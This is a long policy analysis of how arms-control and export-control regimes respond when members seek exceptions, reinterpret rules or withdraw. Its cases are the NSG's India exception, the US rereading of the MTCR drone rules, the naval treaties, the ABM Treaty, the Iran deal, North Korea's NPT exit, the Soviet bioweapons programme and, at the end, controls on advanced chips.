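Some members at first refused to use the exception. In 2008 Australian officials indicated that they would not sell India uranium, and Japan had a similar policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). By the end of 2016 Australia had cleared the way for uranium sales and Japan had signed a nuclear agreement with India. Both governments were building closer ties with India, so the exception was probably not their only reason. But the exception let them change their policies without breaking a rule or asking the group again.

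### Stricter rules for enrichment and reprocessing

In 2011 the group tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing, the most sensitive nuclear technologies. Enrichment plants can turn uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent fuel. For more than thirty years the guidelines had only urged suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling either. After a smuggling ring that had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea was exposed in 2003, Bush asked the group to ban exports of both to countries that didn't yet have the capability.

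Almost all the other members refused. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011) describes how they negotiated criteria for buyers instead. Turkey objected to vague tests such as regional stability, while Brazil and Argentina resisted a requirement for more intrusive inspections. South Africa was the last to agree, in June 2011. Under the new rule, a buyer must belong to the NPT and comply fully with it, which excludes India.

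Indian media accused the group of going back on the 2008 exception. Hibbs rejects this because the exception had kept sensitive technology under the two paragraphs that the group later revised, and members had told India they planned to restrict access further. India's later request to buy enrichment equipment from France failed because of the new rule. The new rule closed one of the gaps that Squassoni had criticised in 2008, though a nuclear test would still not automatically stop trade.

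The members had started work on the stricter rule before the American-Indian deal, so it wasn't a reaction to the exception. Its adoption shows that all 46 governments could still agree on a tighter limit, and that many of them would not weaken it to please India. This restraint was fairly easy, since the United States, Russia and France had no plans to sell India the technology.

### India's attempt to join

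In November 2010 the United States said it favoured admitting India to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Several members feared that India would use its membership to block tighter rules. Joining would not have given India access to enrichment technology, and India would have had to write the 2011 rule denying it that access into its own law. India told some suppliers that it would try to reverse the rule, but that would need the consent of every member.

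American officials pushed hard for a decision in 2016, before President Barack Obama left office. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, obtained India's agreement in principle not to block Pakistan if India joined first. By the end of the year, the United States may have worn down nearly all the reluctant governments except China, according to Hibbs.

China had earlier asked the group to treat applicants without discrimination, which many understood as support for Pakistan. In 2015 it linked India's admission to its own bid to join the missile regime, which Washington opposed. It then insisted that India first join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, a condition that India would never accept. The consensus rule allowed any member to block a decision, but the main objectors in 2008 were small states that wanted good relations with Washington, and they gave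 way. China was a great power with its own reasons to keep India out, and it maintained its objection.

The question was still under discussion in January 2026, when CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, published another paper on India and the group. India is still not a member, but it can buy reactors and fuel from countries that are. Under the 2008 text, the group's chair consults India about changes to the guidelines, but India can't veto them.

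## What happened when the United States reread the missile rules to sell drones?

India's exception to the nuclear rules needed the consent of every supplier. When the United States wanted to sell large drones more freely, it first asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to change their rule. They did not agree, so in July 2020 it announced that it would read the existing rule differently. It stayed in the regime and the text of the guidelines did not change, but by September 2025 it was reviewing drone exports in much the same way as exports of crewed fighter jets.

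### A rule written with missiles in mind

The regime sorts exports into two categories. Category I includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these items whatever their purpose, and authorise them only on "rare occasions". The buyer's government must then give binding assurances, and the seller's government must make sure the buyer uses the item only as agreed. Members may not export factories for Category I items at all. Members have more freedom to export Category II items, which include less capable systems and many dual-use parts and materials.

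An American working group proposed both numbers in June 1983, according to a history quoted in Tom Karako's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (CSIS). A specialist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear power was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact theatre to which such missiles might spread, where about 300 km seemed the shortest distance likely to interest military planners.

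The range and payload limits were based on whether a machine could deliver a nuclear weapon, regardless of what it was built for. Large American drones such as the Reaper and the Global Hawk, designed for surveillance or air strikes, therefore came under the same rule as ballistic missiles. The guidelines exempt crewed aircraft, so a government could sell a fighter able to carry a nuclear bomb even though it was supposed to refuse to sell a much slower drone.

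### How the American reading changed

The United States raised the problem with the other members in 2017 and formally proposed in March 2018 that they treat drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as Category II, unless they were cruise missiles. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020) describes more than two years of talks, which Ford helped to lead as an assistant secretary of state. American officials lowered the proposed limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and excluded drones designed for stealth. The members discussed the proposal at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, but they decide by consensus and some would not agree. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) attributes the deadlock mainly to Russia.

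On 24 July 2020 the United States adopted the change for its own exports. It used the original limit of 800 km/h rather than the 700 km/h it had offered as a compromise, so the governments that had bargained for a stricter limit lost that concession.

Ford argued that the new policy followed the rules because a presumption is not a ban. He wrote that evidence can overcome a court's presumption that a defendant is innocent, and that a good enough reason can likewise justify a Category I export. He was right that the guidelines allow some exports. But a court weighs the evidence about one defendant, whereas the United States decided in advance that a whole class of aircraft had overcome the presumption. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that permits such exports only on rare occasions. American officials still reviewed each sale, but they no longer began by presuming that they would refuse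 it.

The Commerce Department wrote the change into its licensing rules for dual-use drones in January 2021, and President Joe Biden's administration kept it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The change may have made less difference in practice than its supporters hoped. Karako complains that the State Department's non-proliferation offices wrote instructions for applying it that added delays and conditions.

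Biden's own change, a memorandum he signed on 3 January 2025, depended more on the buyer than on the type of equipment. It allowed more flexible review of Category I exports to "certain partners with strong export control systems", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). It covered military missiles and space launchers as well as drones, but still ruled out selling complete factories. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* says it apparently overturned a US policy, in place since 1993, of refusing all Category I exports to non-members. The memorandum took effect at once, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the White House did not release the full text, so outsiders could not tell which partners qualified.

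In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to reconsider the missile regime's restrictions again, and on 15 September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes the department as saying that the regime "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy". Officials would still examine each sale under the general American policy on arms transfers, which takes account of proliferation. But the strong presumption against selling drones, which had been the main thing setting them apart from other weapons, no longer applied.

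### Why not amend the rule, or leave?

The United States could reinterpret the guidelines on its own, while amending them would have required the consent of 34 other governments, including Russia's. The guidelines leave every export to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned, and the regime has no court or committee that could rule the American reading wrong. The president also didn't need a new law from Congress.

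Leaving would also have been simple, since there is no treaty to withdraw from, but the United States would have given up more. Members share information about the exports they have refused, and each can block changes to the control list. American officials have also found the regime's thresholds useful elsewhere. In CSIS's *MTCR Reform* (2025), a discussion among three of its researchers, Karako says the thresholds were the basis for deciding in 2004 which missiles Libya could keep. By staying in, the United States could relax the rule for its own drones and still cite it against other countries' missiles.

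### What had restraint achieved?

American manufacturers had pressed for looser rules for nearly a decade, as sales to their own government levelled off. Their main argument, which Ford adopted, was that when members refused to sell under the old reading, less careful outsiders sold instead, and the buyer got its drones without the conditions Washington would have imposed.

After the United States repeatedly refused to sell them drones, many Middle Eastern governments turned to other suppliers, according to the Washington Institute's *How Washington’s Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*. China sold drones to Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Iraq, all traditional American partners, and some governments in the region worked with China on manufacturing. In those cases American restraint did not keep drones out of the region, and it may have encouraged new production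 there.

One of the rival suppliers, however, was a member of the regime. Turkey, which American officials named alongside China as a competitor, joined in 1997. China and Israel are not members, but China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and Israel also adheres to them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Turkish Bayraktar drones that Ukraine was flying when Russia invaded in 2022 were far too small for Category I, so American companies could have offered a drone of that size without overcoming the strong presumption. Karako nonetheless blames the missile rules for Ukraine's use of Turkish drones rather than American ones. If Turkey sold larger drones, the United States would be competing with another member that had loosened the rule.

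Restraint may also have achieved more than its opponents admitted. In 2020 the White House complained that the rules were "handicapping our partners and allies with subpar technology". If the alternatives were worse, American refusals kept better technology even from buyers who found another seller. Manufacturers may also have overstated the sales they lost. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) quotes Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, who said that the new policy would not win markets that China and Israel already dominated, and that demand was shifting to smaller drones that the strong presumption of denial did not cover. American officials also had other reasons to refuse some sales, such as the fear that adversaries would be able to examine the technology closely.

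There was a fairly strong case for the regime, which is concerned with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to treat slow drones more leniently. Military experts generally think faster vehicles are better at delivering such weapons, and members would still normally refuse to export cruise missiles. Some analysts have warned for at least 25 years that buyers could turn drones into cruise missiles or use them to spread chemical or biological agents, but the Congressional Research Service notes that RAND, an American research organisation, played down the risk from drones in reports of 2014 and 2018. The more serious objection is that one member made the change alone.

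### Can every member now reread the rule?

Stohl told Reuters that the 2020 decision "allows others to ignore international restraints". Van Diepen, a former American non-proliferation official, says that if Washington can use its national discretion to decide which friends may have Category I technology, other governments can claim the same discretion, and some of their friends are American adversaries. He thinks they would most likely describe such exports as help with space launchers. The regime has traditionally treated launchers and ballistic missiles the same way because they are so alike, and Western governments relied on this when they opposed launcher programmes in Iran and North Korea. The 2025 memorandum weakened that argument by allowing some launcher exports to non-members while still opposing non-members' military missiles.

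Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who had both recently served on the National Security Council, defended the memorandum in CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies*. They argued that allies with good conventional missiles would have less reason to build nuclear weapons, and that the United States would still require them to protect the technology. They also noted that Iran and North Korea had developed missiles and drones outside the regime and exported them to Russia. The points about allies are good reasons for Washington to trust them, but they don't answer Van Diepen's objection, because another government could say the same about its own friends. Iran and North Korea were never members, so their conduct is weak evidence of how members would respond to the American example.

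France and Britain may have set a precedent more than twenty years before the American decision. In 1998 they agreed to sell a cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, which is not a member. If the missile could carry 500 kg for 300 km, these two members approved an export much more sensitive than a slow drone. Without firm evidence of the missile's real performance and of how the two governments justified the sale to their partners, it is unclear whether the sale counts as a reinterpretation of the rules.

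Other governments said little in public about the 2020 decision. Most of the criticism came from members of Congress and American arms control experts, according to Brockmann and colleagues. Their review of unilateral reinterpretations up to 2022 describes only American ones, so copying had not become common by then. Many member governments may have kept quiet because they agreed with the policy. Ford said that many had supported the original proposal, and those governments had little reason to protest when Washington adopted something similar on its own.

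China has since issued drone export rules, due to take effect on 18 November 2026, that restrict some higher-risk drones more strictly and make it easier to export others that are now common in civilian use. *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who said the controls would help China meet its non-proliferation commitments. The measures cover dual-use goods, so they don't show how freely China will sell military drones, but they suggest that the American decision has not persuaded Beijing to give up drone controls altogether.

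### From drones to missiles

In 2018 Van Diepen warned that relaxing the rule for drones could help justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. Biden's memorandum later relaxed the rule on those missiles for selected partners. But the United States had begun to loosen its restrictions on allied missiles before it reinterpreted the rule for drones.

When South Korea joined the regime in 2001, it agreed with the United States to limit missiles based on American technology to a range of 300 km and a payload of 500 kg. The two governments raised the range limit to 800 km in 2012 and abolished the restrictions in 2021. That year the United States also decided to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500 kg payload farther than 1,000 km. Australia is a member, but the guidelines give members no preferential treatment. American officials explained to the other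 members why they thought both decisions fitted the guidelines. China criticised the Australian deal, but apparently no member publicly questioned either decision.

North Korea and China gave Washington strong reasons to arm these allies, and it would probably have done so without the change on drones. But the change made it easier to argue that if officials can treat a drone like a fighter jet because both are ordinary weapons, they can treat a conventional missile the same way. Karako makes this argument and wants a presumption in favour of selling missiles to close allies. A bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial for NATO members and several other allies.

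In 2020, Ford disputed only how the rule applied to slow drones, and he wanted to keep it for missiles. Karako says the United States should abandon the regime if it can't accommodate sales to allies. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's work on norms suggests that arguments about whether to keep a rule endanger it more than arguments about how to apply it. In September 2025 the government had not adopted Karako's position, and its new policy apparently applied only to drones.

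### Sales, meetings and what is left of the limit

The clearest test of the new policy is whether it leads to sales that the old one would have prevented. In March 2025 Washington approved eight MQ-9Bs, a version of the Reaper, for Qatar, which is not a member. This was six months before the September decision to review drones like fighter aircraft, so a sale of that kind did not require the new policy. Saudi Arabia's request in spring 2025 for more than 100 MQ-9s would be a bigger test. Washington had earlier refused to sell the kingdom large drones. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) reports that the September decision cleared the way for the sale, which could form part of a $142 billion arms deal. The older reading allowed such exports only on rare occasions, and officials would have struggled to justify more than 100 aircraft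 for one buyer on that basis.

Total drone exports are a poor measure of the policy's effect. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reports SIPRI figures that put the United States and Iran together at 86% of global military drone exports over the past few years. But as late as September 2025, the United States was not giving or selling Ukraine large drones because it feared Russia might capture the technology. So much of the American total probably consists of smaller drones that were never subject to the strong presumption of denial.

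The regime's members continued to meet after 2020, holding plenaries in Sochi in 2021 and Montreux in 2022. NTI also records a plenary in Rio de Janeiro in 2023 and a small change to the control list in April 2024. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement reported that its experts were still in informal contact with the missile regime about control lists. According to Brockmann and colleagues, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, also a member, disrupted the regime's work far more than any earlier conflict between members. They also thought the debate in Washington over whether the regime unfairly restrained American arms exports, especially drones, could threaten the regime's long-term health.

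The forum has lasted better than the limit. The figures of 500 kg and 300 km remain in American export law. The Commerce Department eased exports of smaller civilian drones in 2026, but Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that a rule in force since August retains missile-technology controls on any drone that reaches both figures. Reaching them used to mean that the government would probably refuse the export, but now it mainly means that an American company needs permission. The guidelines still presume refusal for the other members, but their discussions and exchanges of information are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often they still refuse.

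## What happens when a great power leaves a treaty that limits arms?

A departure from a mutual limit on arms is more dangerous for the remaining members than the American reinterpretation of the missile rules was. Members that kept to the old interpretation may have lost some drone sales, but they had no more to fear from American forces. Japan left the naval treaties in the 1930s, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. None of these limits lasted long afterward. Japan's notice ended the main naval treaty for every member, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties, so the American withdrawal ended it. The Iran agreement kept its other members, but they could not give Iran the trade it had expected in return for its restraint.

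### Japan and the naval treaties

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their battleships and aircraft carriers. The American, British and Japanese battleship fleets had to stay within a ratio of 5:5:3, and no new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Merchant ships can be converted into warships, so the treaty also restricted what members could do in peacetime to prepare them for conversion.

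Many Japanese admirals thought a fleet 60% the size of America's was too small. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Japan accepted the ratio after the other powers agreed to freeze the fortification of Pacific islands and naval bases. An American fleet that crossed the ocean to attack Japan would then have to fight without well-equipped bases nearby.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships. It allowed Japan almost 70% of the American tonnage in these ships overall, but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi argued that refusing this compromise would start an arms race Japan couldn't win. He secured the treaty's approval, but a gunman shot him six weeks later and he died of the wound. The treaty's opponents gradually forced its supporters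 out of positions of influence in the navy.

The Washington treaty could not end before 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a member had to give notice at least two years earlier. Otherwise the treaty would continue until two years after a member gave notice. In either case, one member's notice ended the treaty for all five.

Japan's notice reached Washington on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Cordell Hull pointed out that the limits still applied for two years, which left time to negotiate. The treaty would then end for all five powers, so Japan could not build freely while its rivals remained bound. But the other four could keep limits without Japan only by writing a new treaty.

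The treaty's members met in London in December 1935. Japan demanded a "common upper limit", which would have changed the ratio from 5:5:3 to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3. The head of the American delegation told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that equal fleets would make Japan superior, because the countries had different needs and vulnerabilities. Japan could keep its ships in the western Pacific, while Britain and the United States had other waters to defend. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

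Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty that March. It limited the size and guns of each ship but not a navy's total tonnage. Members also had to tell one another what they planned to build, and wait at least four months after giving a ship's details before starting work on it.

The 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* allowed for the possibility that Japan would build bigger ships. Under Article 25, often called the escalator clause, members could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that broke them. A member that wanted to do so had to tell the others exactly how far it would go and why. The members would then consult to keep the excess as small as possible. Three months after the first notification, every member was free to exceed the limits, unless they had agreed otherwise.

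Another clause limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but raised the limit to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 inches by April 1937. According to a 1937 telegram published by the U.S. State Department, Britain planned to appeal to Japan to accept 14 inches and to avoid any action that would make others use the escalator clause and "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not accept, and the limit became 16 inches.

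In November 1937 Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The following February it refused to tell the United States what it was building, arguing that sharing information would do little for fair disarmament unless governments also limited the size of their fleets. France complained to its partners that it could not be certain Japan was building ships above 35,000 tons, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. In April 1938, five months after work on the *Yamato* began, the press report *Navy Strength* relayed a warning from Japanese naval circles that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others actually exceeded 35,000 tons.

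The members agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Hansard (1938) records that Britain had wanted a lower limit and intended for the time being to build nothing above 40,000 tons. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day, and Italy acceded to the *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) in December. The escalator clause had kept the treaty in force and held the increase to 29%. But the clause depended on the members knowing what a non-member was building, and because of Japanese secrecy they set a limit well below the size of the ship they were responding to. In September 1939 Britain and France went to war, which entitled them to suspend the treaty altogether.

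The limits on total fleet size lapsed at the end of 1936, and the limits on individual ships weakened over the next three years. Japan was now free to build two giant battleships and fortify its islands, but its departure also freed the United States, a much richer rival, to exceed the treaty limits. Before the treaties lapsed, Congress had already authorized Roosevelt to build more than 100 new ships, enough to bring the navy up to those limits. In 1940, Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70%.

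### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against long-range missiles. Each could keep two defensive sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. If neither side could stop the other's missiles, neither needed more missiles to overwhelm the defences, and neither could hope to strike first and block the retaliation.

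The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, saying the treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect the following June and ended the treaty, which had only two parties.

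Russia's immediate response was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, and proposed further cuts in nuclear weapons. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it would no longer be bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. It had never entered into force, and the Russian parliament had made its approval conditional on the United States staying in the missile defence treaty.

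Russia had little money to spare, but it could cheaply preserve its ability to overwhelm American defences by keeping old multiple-warhead missiles that it would otherwise have had to scrap. It didn't have to build a national missile defence of its own.

Russia's longer-term response is harder to assess. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a warhead that glides and manoeuvres towards its target, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone. He described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Sceptics reply that Soviet designers had started work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, and that American defences were too small to justify such weapons. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory, while SIPRI (2026) puts Russia's deployed warheads at about 1,800 in January 2026.

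But weapons take decades to develop, and Russian planners had to consider what American defences might become. The old treaty banned space-based interceptors, which are part of the Golden Dome project that President Donald Trump announced in 2025. The withdrawal probably didn't give Russia the idea for the gliding warhead, but it gave the military a strong argument for finishing it. Funding records from before and after 2002 would help show how much the withdrawal mattered.

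For many years, the United States gained only a little by withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It could test and deploy defences that the treaty had forbidden, but two decades later it still had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors on its territory, partly because they were expensive and technically difficult to build. If Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, overcomes those obstacles, the withdrawal could have much larger consequences than it has had so far.

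Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, signed in 2010, restricted each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numbers. The two governments stopped regularly exchanging the data they had used to check compliance. The suspension weakened the limit, but neither side withdrew before the treaty expired on schedule in February 2026. SIPRI found little sign at the end of 2025 that talks on any new framework were close. Its estimates of deployed warheads, 1,770 American and 1,796 Russian, don't prove that either side exceeded 1,550, because SIPRI includes weapons stored at bomber bases and the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead.

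### The Iran nuclear agreement

The nuclear limits in the 2015 agreement with Iran applied only to Iran. For about 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kg of it. It would also run far fewer centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to the lifting of sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

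A country that has enriched uranium to 60% has already done nearly all the work needed to reach 90%, the level usually associated with weapons. The percentage is the share of atoms that are uranium-235, the kind that a reactor or bomb needs. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235. Suppose, as a simplification, that centrifuges keep all 7 and remove only other atoms. To reach 3.67%, they must remove 809 atoms, which leaves 191. To reach 60%, they must remove another 179, which leaves 12. To reach 90%, they need to remove only 4 more.

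Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that they did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The United States restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran.

Every other member stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after the United States left. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, which completed only one transaction. During the pipeline dispute of 1982, European governments had backed companies that wanted to honour existing contracts. This time many companies preferred to leave Iran, because access to American customers and banks was worth more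 to them than Iranian trade. The Europeans could therefore keep their own promises without delivering the benefit Iran had bargained for.

Iran kept to the limits for about a year. In May 2019 it announced that it would reduce its compliance in steps, citing a provision of the agreement that released it if sanctions returned. In July it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Each step put pressure on the Europeans while leaving Iran room to return to the agreement. Talks with President Joe Biden's administration failed to restore the agreement, and by 2024 American officials put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

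The American departure hurt Iran, whose oil exports fell sharply. But Iran did not accept the broader agreement that Trump wanted, and the United States lost influence over the original one. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the original agreement contained a procedure, known as snapback, that would restore earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. When the United States tried to use it in 2020, most Council members said it had given up that right by leaving.

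Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the Iran nuclear agreement after the United States left, so they could use its procedure for restoring UN sanctions in 2025. In the Security Council vote of 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported keeping the sanctions lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Russia and China could not save the agreement with a veto, because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The agreement formally expired that October.

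By then, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day war in June 2025. SIPRI judges that the attacks undermined their stated aim of preventing proliferation, because they led to the end of continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September to take steps towards restoring access, but the Arms Control Association reports that Iran suspended the agreement when the UN sanctions returned. In February 2026 the agency said it could not verify whether Iran had stopped all enrichment, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). American and Israeli strikes started another war on 28 February.

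Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that in June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. They soon disagreed about what it meant for inspections. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the deal gave his inspectors access, just after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans for this. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

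The agency's inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month, but not the bombed sites. The inspectors do not know what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran said in November 2026 that it would not admit them to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Grossi had told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged facilities. But JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it has never inspected.

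The bombing may have reduced how much enriched uranium Iran can produce, but it is a poor substitute for the agreed limit. Under the agreement, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium Iran had declared and could check where it was.

### Why nobody followed North Korea

North Korea first announced that it was leaving the NPT in March 1993, but suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it had 60 by January 2026.

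No other member has followed North Korea out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea and Japan had the strongest reason to leave. Both had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but American promises of protection made it less dangerous to go without them. Leaving would also have put those alliances and their civil nuclear trade at risk. Most other members were too far from North Korea for its weapons to change their security much.

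After North Korea left the NPT, the treaty and its limit survived for nearly every other country. North Korea gained a deterrent but faced isolation and severe sanctions, which made its path unattractive to richer countries. Leaving may now be becoming more attractive. SIPRI thinks that American promises of protection are becoming less credible, and that the 2025 war against Iran showed how vulnerable states without nuclear weapons are to attack by states that have them. Iran was still a member of the NPT when it was bombed, so the war may give other governments a stronger reason to leave than North Korea's exit did.

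### A hidden breach of the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows peaceful research, but laboratories can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and to grow germs for weapons, and the convention has no inspectors to check which they are doing.

The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments of the Biological Weapons Convention, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. It hid much of the work in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaching the convention but did not leave it. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and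 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States had its own reasons to stay in the convention. It had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and saw little military use for germs. In the model's terms, the rival's breach added too little danger to justify matching it. By the time the full extent of the Soviet programme became public, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia had promised to stop.

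The convention now has 190 parties and none has formally left, but membership is little evidence of compliance. Most members apparently kept to the limit, while the Soviet Union ran one of the largest programmes in history. Because that programme was secret, it did not openly challenge the rule, but the secrecy also let it continue for nearly twenty years. Members still lack a reliable way to detect another secret programme. The United States rejected a draft agreement on verification in 2001, and SIPRI reports that procedural disputes again blocked a substantive outcome in 2025.

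### Had the treaties already failed?

A great power's exit may only be a sign of a conflict that had already destroyed the treaty's basis. The U.S. Naval Institute's history supports this view of the naval treaties. In 1922 governments hoped that cutting military spending would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, shipbuilding looked like a way to revive the economy, and the size of a navy had become a measure of national status. Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations. Davis told senators that only Britain and the United States were willing to continue the old ratios at the London conference, so the system might have ended even if Japan had stayed.

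Political support for the limits had weakened by the time Japan gave notice, but they still restrained shipbuilding. Japan's admirals wanted to leave because the treaties kept them from building the fleet they wanted, and Roosevelt was still planning to build up to the limits rather than past them. Japan's notice set the date when the ceilings would end, and its refusal to join the new treaty gave the remaining members a reason to raise the limits on individual ships.

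The objection fits the missile defence treaty less well. Relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good in 2001, and Bush argued that the treaty belonged to a Cold War that had ended. If anything had undermined the treaty's basis, it was reduced hostility and American concern about other countries. Russia still wanted the treaty but could not maintain a two-party limit alone.

In Iran's case, the timing of events counts strongly against the objection that the agreement would have failed anyway. Apart from small excesses of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, Iran kept to the main nuclear limits until the United States left and restored sanctions. It first enriched uranium above 3.67% fourteen months after the American withdrawal, when the other members had tried and failed to make staying worthwhile for Iran. The agreement might still have failed later if the United States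 had stayed, since American critics had opposed it from the start and Iran and Israel remained enemies throughout.

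## Can shared controls on advanced chips outlast Russian vetoes and American exemptions?

Controls on advanced chips also limit supply, and both Russia and the United States have strained them. Since 2022 Russia has used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to keep new chip technology off the shared control list. The United States pressed its allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, but in 2025 it began licensing sales of its own AI chips there. European governments have tightened their controls since then, though the Dutch are resisting an American bill that would make them go further.

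### Who can withhold advanced chips

AI companies need very large numbers of chips. An H200, made for the American company Nvidia, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision often used for training. At 40% of that speed, one H200 would take about 80 years to complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues proposed. A thousand H200s would take about a month. Governments that limit how many chips a country can get therefore also limit how much AI it can train.

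Only a few countries control the steps needed to make advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them. South Korean companies supply much of the fast memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential equipment.

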